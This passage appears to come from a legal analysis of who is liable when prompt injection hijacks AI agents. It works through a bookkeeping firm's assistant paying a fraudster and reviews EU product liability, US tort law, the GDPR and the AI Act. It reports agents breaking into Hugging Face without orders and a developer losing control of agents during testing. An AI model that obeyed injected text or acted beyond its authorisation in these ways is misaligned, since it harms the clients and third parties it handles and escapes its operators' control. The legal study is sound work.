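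California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

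OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This would be a risky defence to negligence, because if every lab has identified the problem, a court could easily find that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

The LASST case could produce an early ruling on AB 316. A judge may have to decide whether a company "knowingly" causes a break-in when its agents do something that nobody ordered. AB 316 bars the autonomy defence, but that does not by itself prove knowledge, so LASST probably needs its evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI could also argue that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and its agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

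California's case could show how courts treat a developer's own test results as evidence of foreseeability. That would be useful to the bookkeeping clients, because developers publish how often injections succeed against their models. But neither California's suit nor LASST's rests on an ordinary negligence claim for a victim's losses, and OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Even if LASST and California won on every claim, the rulings would not settle who pays when a criminal exploits one company's model inside another company's product.

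### Losses that remain after reasonable care

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Suppose 1,000 firms like the bookkeeper all adopt the payment and recipient checks, and no further precaution is worth its cost. If each firm still has a 0.2% chance per year of losing $500,000 of its clients' money, about two firms will do so each year. Nobody was careless, so the clients have no negligence claim, although they had no say in the use of AI and the firms saved money by using it.

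Critics add that a claimant must identify a particular precaution the defendant should have taken. Courts seldom accept "do not use the technology" as that precaution, so a company can avoid liability by being careful in every detail, even as it expands an activity that harms more people each year. Finding the missing precaution may also require experts and access to a developer's internal records, which few small clients could afford.

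Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of applying negligence to companies that build general-purpose models, and calls it the common law's most general and flexible ground for a claim. That flexibility is an advantage here because the required care can rise as detectors improve, without new legislation. A court can also examine the decision to give an agent a particular power. It may never find it careless to use AI for bookkeeping, but it can find it careless to give an assistant unlimited authority to pay strangers. The law does not normally compensate people for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The UKJT accepts this result for AI, saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

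The critics are right about the two unlucky firms, and flexibility does not help their clients. But the problem is smaller than "nobody can prevent prompt injection" implies, because the firm's checks would have removed nine tenths of the risk in the example. The bigger obstacle for these clients is the limit on liability for financial losses, which may protect the developer even if they prove that it was careless. Ramakrishnan's defence does not remove that obstacle, because it presents tort law mainly as a way to govern risks of physical injury. Liability without fault would not help the clients against the developer either, unless it also covered financial losses.

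## Applying product liability law

The bookkeeping clients' negligence claim depends on what each company did or failed to do. Under product liability law, a manufacturer may be liable however careful it was, if its product was defective and the defect caused harm. Product liability covers fewer kinds of loss than negligence does and usually does not cover stolen money, although liability regardless of care looks well suited to an attack that nobody can fully prevent.

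### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so a model released in November 2026 would normally stay under the old rules. A later update could bring the model under the new rules if it changed the model enough to count as a new product.

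The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. In the preamble to their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the European Parliament and Council defend liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, including software that customers only access over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book with bad tax advice is not liable under these rules. An assistant that makes a payment is running software, so it counts as a product.

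A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The bookkeeping firm built its own assistant, so in the EU it would probably be the assistant's manufacturer, and the model's developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If the firm had bought a finished assistant and used it as intended, the seller would be the manufacturer and the firm would normally have no liability under the directive.

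### Is a weakness that every model has a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than a particular customer, is entitled to expect. A court considers everything relevant, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, the other products it will be connected to, and any cybersecurity requirements related to safety.

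The developer would argue that the public can't be entitled to a model that ignores every injection if no company can build one, just as people accept that kitchen knives cut fingers. The clients could reply that the whole industry may be selling an unsafe product. If every carmaker sold brakes that sometimes failed when a stranger shouted at the car, all of those cars would be defective.

Defectiveness is easier to judge for the finished assistant than for the model. A reasonable person might accept that a general-purpose model sometimes follows hostile text, but would hardly expect accounting software to send $300,000 to an unknown account because an invoice contained instructions to do so. Susceptibility to injection alone therefore probably does not make a general-purpose model defective, but an assistant that is susceptible and can also make payments without checks probably is defective.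 No court has yet applied the directive to either.

Test results would be of limited help to the clients. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. If attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 40% of the time against one model and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, that difference alone would not make the first model defective. It would still be evidence of what developers can achieve, and so of what the public may reasonably expect.

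Warnings would not help the developer much either. According to the preamble, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot escape liability by listing everything that might go wrong. This weakens the "known issue" replies that Cursor and Google gave to researchers. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must also take into account any failure to prevent it. A company that sells an injection detector may therefore face higher expectations than the company whose model the detector protects.

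### The developer as a maker of components

When a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from the manufacturer of either the component or the product. The component's manufacturer has a defence if the design of the finished product caused the defect. In the bookkeeping case, the developer would argue that the assistant was unsafe because the firm let it pay unconfirmed accounts. This defence is strong if the developer supplied only a general-purpose model, but weaker if it sold the model specifically for unattended payments.

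A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying somebody else's product. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it adds to the danger and changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. If the firm bought an assistant designed only to draft emails and connected it to its clients' bank accounts, it would probably take on a manufacturer's liability for the modified assistant, except for defects in parts that the change did not affect.

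The answer would be different if the seller had advertised the bank connection, because the seller would then have foreseen the change and perhaps consented to it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. A developer whose model can call any tool has therefore not consented to every tool its customers connect.

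Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Developers of hosted models can seldom use this defence, because they keep control of the software and can update it. They remain liable if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary security update. If EchoLeak had destroyed a consumer's files during the months before Microsoft completed its patch, Microsoft could not have escaped liability by showing that the product was safe when released.

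### Getting the evidence

Under the directive, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as prompts, test results or records of which safeguards were running. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. A defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant.

The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An assistant that deletes everything in a folder when asked to summarise an email might well qualify, but one that pays a plausible invoice probably would not.

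Once a claimant has established the defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its causal role, when the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with replays in which the model does not act on the hostile text.

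### The attacker's crime and the state of the art

The directive largely removes the argument that the fraudster's crime broke the chain of causation. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when the product's defect also helped to cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which closely describes prompt injection. The claimant must still prove the defect, and a successful attack does not automatically do so.

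The rule covers careless third parties as well as criminals. A developer liable to an injured consumer could not reduce the compensation on the ground that a deployer had given the agent too many permissions. If the deployer was also liable, the developer could seek contribution from it under national law. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. The preamble gives the example of an injured person who negligently fails to install an update.

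Developers may have more hope of using the state-of-the-art defence. It protects a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Developers measure prompt injection in their own system cards, so arguing that nobody knows how to fix it would not establish the defence. A developer might try the defence for a new kind of attack, but a court could find that the general weakness was well known. Member states may also withhold the defence in some circumstances.

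### Why the bookkeeping clients would probably recover nothing

None of this would help the clients much. Only people, not companies, can be injured persons under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over the claim. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not create liability on their own.

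The claim for the $300,000 fails because the clients lost money without any damage to their property. The claim for the $200,000 fails because the attacker copied the records and did not destroy them, and because they were business records. Clients that are companies could not claim in any case, because only natural persons can. A sole proprietor is a natural person but would still fail on the other grounds.

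The result changes if the victim is a consumer. Suppose a retired teacher uses a developer's finished assistant to tidy her email and cloud folders. A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant delete her family photographs, and a recovery service charges her €1,800 to restore them. She could claim that sum from the developer. If she could restore them free from a backup, she would have no material loss. She could claim for distress only if her country's law allows it. The developer's standard terms could not cap her claim.

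| Loss caused by the injection | Covered by the directive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bookkeeping client's money goes to a fraudster | No | Purely financial loss |
| A bookkeeping client's records leak | No | A leak is not destruction, and the data are professional |
| A self-employed designer's work files disappear | No | The data are professional |
| A consumer's family photographs disappear | Yes, if the product was defective | Destruction of personal data |
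| An attacker copies and publishes the photographs | Not by itself | Invasion of privacy, left to other laws |
| A consumer's savings go to a fraudster | No | Purely financial loss |

The teacher could recover €1,800 for photographs but nothing for €40,000 of stolen savings, which seems odd. The legislators were extending a law about bodily harm and damaged property, and they left financial losses to contract, negligence and other rules. Because money is an obvious target for anyone who hijacks an agent, the directive will not cover many of the most likely losses.

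If the developer were based outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a model supplied this way into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and may have no developer to share that liability with.

#### Which countries have changed their laws

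Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Mondaq, Germany's federal cabinet adopted a bill on 17 December 2025 and it went to parliament. Pinsent Masons' *German businesses must assess product liability frameworks ahead of EU deadline*, written as the deadline approached, still describes the German measure as a draft. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* tracks implementation in selected member states. A claimant should check whether the country concerned has implemented the directive, because an individual generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law contains it. If a country is late, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

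The bookkeeping clients lost more when the European Commission, seeing no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal covered claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants, whether companies or individuals, obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Without it, business victims must rely on national negligence law.

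### Defective design and missing warnings in the United States

US product liability law is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. Claims usually concern a manufacturing defect, a design defect or a failure to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle in a batch. A model that follows injected instructions is normally working as its developer built it, so the clients would have to base their claim on the design or the warnings.

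Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another influential summary of US law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative does not have to be perfect, which helps the clients because a developer cannot defend a weak model by pointing out that every model has some weakness. If another training method or a detector would have cut the risk by three quarters at a modest cost, a reasonable alternative existed.

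The alternative design must also leave the product useful. ASIDE would not qualify for agents on the results so far, because the models that used it mostly lost the ability to call tools. The clients also could not simply describe a safer design that the firm should have chosen for its payment system, because the developer did not design that system. This test weighs costs and benefits much as negligence does, so "strict liability" is a slightly misleading name for design claims in many states.

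California also lets some claimants rely on consumer expectations. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that a product can be defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. If the claimant instead argues that the design was too risky and shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would help claimants when the developer holds most of the evidence.

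The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* protects makers of some useful products that nobody can make safe, provided they prepare them properly and give suitable warnings. Courts have applied this rule mainly to drugs and medical devices. A developer might seek the same protection by comparing its model to a drug with unavoidable side effects. But a model that drafts newsletters and pays bills lacks the medical urgency behind the rule, and a deployer can remove much of the danger by limiting what the model can do.

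A failure-to-warn claim would depend on whether reasonable instructions could have reduced the risk. The bookkeeping clients never saw the developer's documents, so only a warning to the firm could have helped. If the developer had plainly told its customers not to let the model pay new accounts without verification, the claim would probably fail. A vague sentence about possible errors would protect the developer less. Even a clear warning does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

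#### Is an AI service a product?

Product liability in the US developed around physical goods. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and a hosted model has features of both. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a book that had led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because their complaint was about its ideas. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

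Reason (2025) named *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both brought after teenagers' suicides, as cases that could clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, an unwanted bank transfer should be easier to treat as a product failure than a harmful conversation, because the complaint is about what the software did. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and it does not bind other courts.

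Even if every court called the assistant a product, US product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, which judges leave to contract law. The clients' position would therefore probably be as bad in California as in the EU, and a consumer whose savings disappeared would have the same problem.

### How the AI LEAD Act would divide liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Its separate sections on developers and deployers both refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so it appears to cover business victims that the European directive leaves out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and supplying a defective or unreasonably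 dangerous product. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

The National Law Review reports that deployers could also ask a court to dismiss them from a case when the developer is available and solvent. In the bookkeeping case, the firm could be liable as a developer if connecting a model to a bank account is a substantial modification. If the developer sold the model for exactly that purpose, the firm might be dismissed, and the clients would have only the developer to pursue. That would be a strange result, because the firm had the cheapest reliable way to stop the payment.

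The bill would also make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they limit liability unreasonably. The developer's $24,000 cap would be an obvious target, although a court might find it reasonable between two businesses. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, even over harm that predates the law. Applying the law retroactively raises fairness and due process concerns, according to the National Law Review.

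### The proposals of autumn 2026

The Hugging Face break-in revived interest in liability. In September, Senate negotiators discussed making technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government enforcement of such a duty might prevent some attacks, but it would not necessarily compensate victims.

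At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called agents "a product" and said that the people who made them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

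The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is narrower than Ohm's proposal. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and impose criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability.

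The existing hacking law requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why this requirement is a poor fit for companies whose agents break in without orders. Ohm suggested at the hearing that the reports on Hugging Face would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". If we make the same substitution in the bookkeeping case, the assistant becomes an employee whom a fraudster tricked into using the firm's own payment system. The fraudster committed a crime, but the assistant did not obviously hack anything, so the Hawley-Murphy bill would probably not help the clients.

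Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act may be more relevant because the bookkeeping clients are third parties. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation in October. The clients could not rely on any of these bills today.

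#### Federal law and the states

Congress can also displace, or pre-empt, state law, but it has not passed a general law that does so for AI liability. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

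Whether federal law will override state liability law is still unsettled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws while creating a federal duty of care. The effect on victims would depend on the wording. A law that overrode only statutes written for AI might remove California's AB 316 but leave ordinary negligence and product claims in place. If it also overrode those claims and gave victims no federal right to sue, the bookkeeping clients would be worse off. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

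### Should developers be strictly liable?

The best argument for strict developer liability is that some losses remain even when everyone has been careful. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms that all used proper payment checks would still expect two losses a year of $500,000 each. If the developer had to pay for both, it could add $1,000 a year to each firm's bill, about 4% for a customer that already pays $24,000. Those who benefit from the assistants would share the cost, and no client would lose everything through bad luck. The developer could also reduce the cost for all 1,000 firms by improving one model, and clients would not need to search the developer's records for proof of carelessness.

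But the deployer chooses the permissions. In the earlier example without a detector, if the developer had to pay for every loss, the firm could save $4,000 a year by dropping its checks. The developer's expected bill for that firm's losses would then rise from $1,000 to $10,000. The developer might respond by raising its price for everyone, including customers whose assistants cannot access a bank account.

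Supporters of strict liability answer that the developer could charge more for risky uses, make payment checks a condition of the contract, or pay the victim and then seek contribution from the deployer. But a developer that supplies only the model cannot see what a deployer's tools do, so it would struggle to set the right price or enforce the condition, and contribution would protect it only if the deployer could pay.

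The objection is much weaker when the developer sells a finished agent. The retired teacher did not design her assistant's permissions, and the developer could have made it ask before deleting a whole folder, so strict liability makes good sense for the loss of her photographs. But when a business connects a model to its own payment system, the business is best able to stop a fraudulent transfer, and making the developer pay regardless of fault would weaken the business's incentive to do so.

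## Checking duties under data protection, cybersecurity and AI law

European product liability law does not cover the bookkeeping clients' leaked records. The main law that might cover them is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies if the firm and its clients are in the EU. It protects people, not companies, so it covers only the parts of the clients' ledgers that contain information about customers, employees and other individuals.

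### Who is the controller and who is the processor

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent cannot be either. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as a guide for organisations that use agents. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the guide attributes an agent's processing to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and "essential means" of that processing. Essential means include which data to use, about whom, and for how long, but a processor can choose its own software without becoming a controller.

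The newsletter secureagentics argues that the deployer is the controller and has to report any breach. This is right for a company whose agent summarises its own customers' complaints, but probably wrong for the bookkeeping firm. The clients decide what their ledgers are for, and the firm keeps them on the clients' instructions. Each client is therefore probably the controller of its own records, with the firm as its processor and the developer as a sub-processor (a processor engaged by another processor).

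| Situation | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps a client's ledger with the assistant | The client | The firm, with the developer as sub-processor |
| The firm uses the assistant for its own staff records | The firm | The developer |
| The developer trains a new model on customers' prompts for its own purposes | The developer, for the training | None, unless it hires one |
| The developer sells a finished assistant to a consumer | Usually the developer | Any company it hires to run the service |

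The firm needed the clients' authorisation before it sent their data to the developer. The firm remains fully liable to the clients if the developer fails in its data protection duties. The developer's $24,000 liability cap does not reduce what the firm owes them.

A developer becomes a controller when it decides the purposes of processing itself, for example by training on the ledgers without instructions to do so, but only for that processing. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that a website with a Facebook button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, training on the ledgers would not make the developer a controller for the email that sent them to the fraudster.

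Roles are harder to assign when an agent is another company's service or calls on outside services. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the Spanish guide requires a specific analysis in these cases and expects the controller to document where the data goes. The UK's data protection authority, as quoted by secureagentics, doubts that making end users responsible for governance will be "workable in all cases" and suggests that suppliers may eventually have to build in more controls.

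### What counts as appropriate security

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. The leading case on this duty followed a hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, which became public in July 2019. Data on more than six million people appeared online, and several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or blackmail or kidnap her. The agency answered that it had taken precautions and that outsiders had committed the crime.

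In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not to prevent every breach. But the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. A criminal's involvement does not excuse a controller that made the breach possible by neglecting its duties, though the controller can still escape liability by proving that its neglect did not cause the harm.

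National courts must examine the precautions, how the controller applied them and their practical effect. They don't always need an expert's report, and they can't treat one as automatically decisive. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a scholarly case note, calls this the court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

Under the ruling, using a model that sometimes follows hostile text does not by itself breach the GDPR. But the ruling also reverses the burden of proof that the clients faced in negligence. If the people named in the ledgers sue the clients as controllers, the clients have to defend an assistant they did not choose. They can at least demand evidence from the firm, because the GDPR requires the contract to oblige a processor to give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

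That evidence would probably not be good enough. The firm let its assistant send client records to outsiders by email without an employee's approval. Blocking such messages required only ordinary technology, and in the earlier example the firm's checks cost less than the losses they would have prevented.

Article 32 also mentions regular testing. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, warns that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or supplier to another. A test run before the developer's last update would therefore be weak evidence that security was appropriate on the day of the attack.

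If the developer is a processor, it has its own duty under Article 32, but the extent of this duty is unclear. The developer could argue that it kept the prompts secure on its servers and that the firm's email tool caused the leak. People whose data was in the ledgers could reply that the model's output, which called for the email, was part of the developer's processing. The second argument is plausible, but the Bulgarian case does not settle it because that case concerned a controller. The case also leaves some doubt about who has the burden of proof when the defendant is a processor.

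### The 72-hour deadline

Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the controller must usually tell them too.

Suppose the firm discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on a Monday and tells its clients at noon. Each client would normally have until noon on Thursday to report. A client can send an incomplete report and add details later, so it does not have to wait for an expert to work out from the logs why the assistant sent the records.

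The deadline may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simpler data protection and cyber reporting rules. The Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches need reporting, but no obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council will next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

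### Who compensates the people in the records

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress. They must show that they suffered damage, since a breach of the rules alone is not enough. *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the Bulgarian ruling, confirms that fear of misuse can count as damage, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded. A well-founded fear would be easier to establish here than after an accidental leak, because the records went to a known fraudster.

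A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid in full can seek contribution from the others.

Suppose the clients' $200,000 loss consists of $60,000 in compensation they paid to 200 people, at $300 each, and $140,000 in lost business and the cost of dealing with the leak. Under Article 82, the clients could recover from the firm, and perhaps the developer, whatever part of the $60,000 each was responsible for. The $140,000 is harder to recover this way because the GDPR protects individuals' data, not companies', so the clients would mainly have to rely on their contracts with the firm. The GDPR is also unlikely to help with the stolen $300,000, because the clients lost it through a payment and not through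 misuse of personal data.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into use, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The bookkeeping firm is both provider and deployer of its assistant, because a company that builds a system for its own use counts as a provider.

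The strictest duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), changed when those duties start to apply. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, and is separate from the data protection proposal still under negotiation.

| Role | Main duties on security, oversight and information | Start date |
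|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of such a model with "systemic risk" | Also test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The same |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Make it resistant to attack, keep logs, allow human oversight and give deployers instructions | 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
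| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and report serious incidents | The same |
| Any provider or deployer of an AI system | Support staff in learning about AI | February 2025 |

High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or outputs by exploiting weaknesses, a security duty that closely fits prompt injection. The provider must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including AI models, on the information and technical help it needs to comply. The Omnibus introduces possible fines for breaching this agreement requirement, which should make it harder for a developer to withhold information from the companies that build on its model.

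But the bookkeeping assistant is almost certainly not high-risk. The Act's list covers uses such as screening job applicants, grading students and assessing people's creditworthiness. Agents that pay invoices, sort email, arrange meetings or draft letters normally fall outside it. An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but under the Omnibus this does not include systems intended only for user assistance, automation or convenience. The assistant could become high-risk if the firm asked it to decide which of a client's individual customers deserved credit.

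The Act therefore requires little of the firm, even though its assistant could lose $500,000 in minutes. The Act classifies AI systems by their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights much more than by their risks to money. The firm must still support AI literacy, but the Omnibus made this duty less demanding. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the earlier wording required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

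The developer's duty to explain its model's limits is more useful. The Act does not explicitly require it to publish an attack success rate, but a developer that knew its model often obeyed hidden text and did not disclose this would struggle to claim that it had explained those limits. Other duties are less relevant than they sound. For example, the security duty for models with systemic risk is largely meant to protect the model itself from threats such as theft, and a model protected in this way may still obey instructions hidden in a fraudulent invoice.

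### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of connected hardware and software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises European Commission guidance from July 2026, under which the Act normally covers software that users download or install, but not software they only access remotely. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives a browser extension as an example of covered software. The guidance is not binding, and the two summaries differ on whether the Commission has formally adopted it.

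The bookkeeping firm built its assistant for its own use and reached the model over the internet, so the Act probably applies to neither company. If the firm had installed an accounting program with a built-in agent, the seller would have had a manufacturer's duties. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. Another company's general-purpose model would probably not meet that test, but the seller would still have to assess the risk of using it.

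Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. Orrick reports that manufacturers will have to judge cyber risks against the level of security the law requires, and cannot rely on cost or their own tolerance for risk. If the available measures cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This is stricter than negligence law, which weighs costs against risks. A seller that cannot make its agent resist hidden instructions might have to remove the agent's ability to make payments without approval.

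#### Reporting duties since September 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and more detail within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Act's text on EUR-Lex also requires manufacturers to tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how to limit the damage.

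Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a complaint or a media report can start a manufacturer's time limit for reporting an attack. If the manufacturer's support desk ignores a customer's email about an agent that paid a stranger, the manufacturer could miss the 24-hour deadline before its security team hears of the attack.

What manufacturers should report is less clear when the weakness is permanent. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to cover a model's tendency to follow hostile text, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer must report every new attack that works or only the first. A flaw that nobody has used maliciously is easier to classify. If researchers had found EchoLeak in an installed product this autumn, the manufacturer would probably not have had to report it, because there was no evidence of criminal use.

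### How a broken rule affects a claim for damages

Victims need their own right to sue because regulators' fines do not go to them. The GDPR provides one, but the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act contain no general right to damages, so victims have to use national law for breaches of those acts. In Germany, a person can claim damages, including for purely financial losses, for breach of a law intended to protect people like them. In England, a claim for breach of a statute depends on whether Parliament intended individuals to be able to sue. In many US states, breach of a safety statute can itself establish negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. Under the EU's product liability rules, breach of a mandatory safety requirement can also create a presumption that the product was defective.

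The victim still has to prove that the breach of duty caused the loss. If the firm waited ten days to tell its clients about the leak, it would break the GDPR. But the fraudster already had the records, so the delay would have caused only the harm that an earlier warning would have prevented. That might include the loss if the fraudster used the records to trick a client's customer on the eighth day.

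Reporting an incident is not an admission of liability. The Cyber Resilience Act provides that the "mere act of notification" does not increase a manufacturer's liability, but a victim can still sue over the flaw that the report describes.

Compliance is not a complete defence either. The bookkeeping firm could satisfy every duty the AI Act places on it and still be negligent, because the Act requires so little of it. Official guidance is useful mainly as evidence of what a careful organisation should have known. *AI Insights* calls failure to protect users "a breach of duty", but it is practical advice, not a ruling on who can sue. The NCSC's December 2025 warning to plan for residual risk is better evidence against a deployer, because it identifies the danger and sets out how organisations should respond.

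### The main equivalents in the United States

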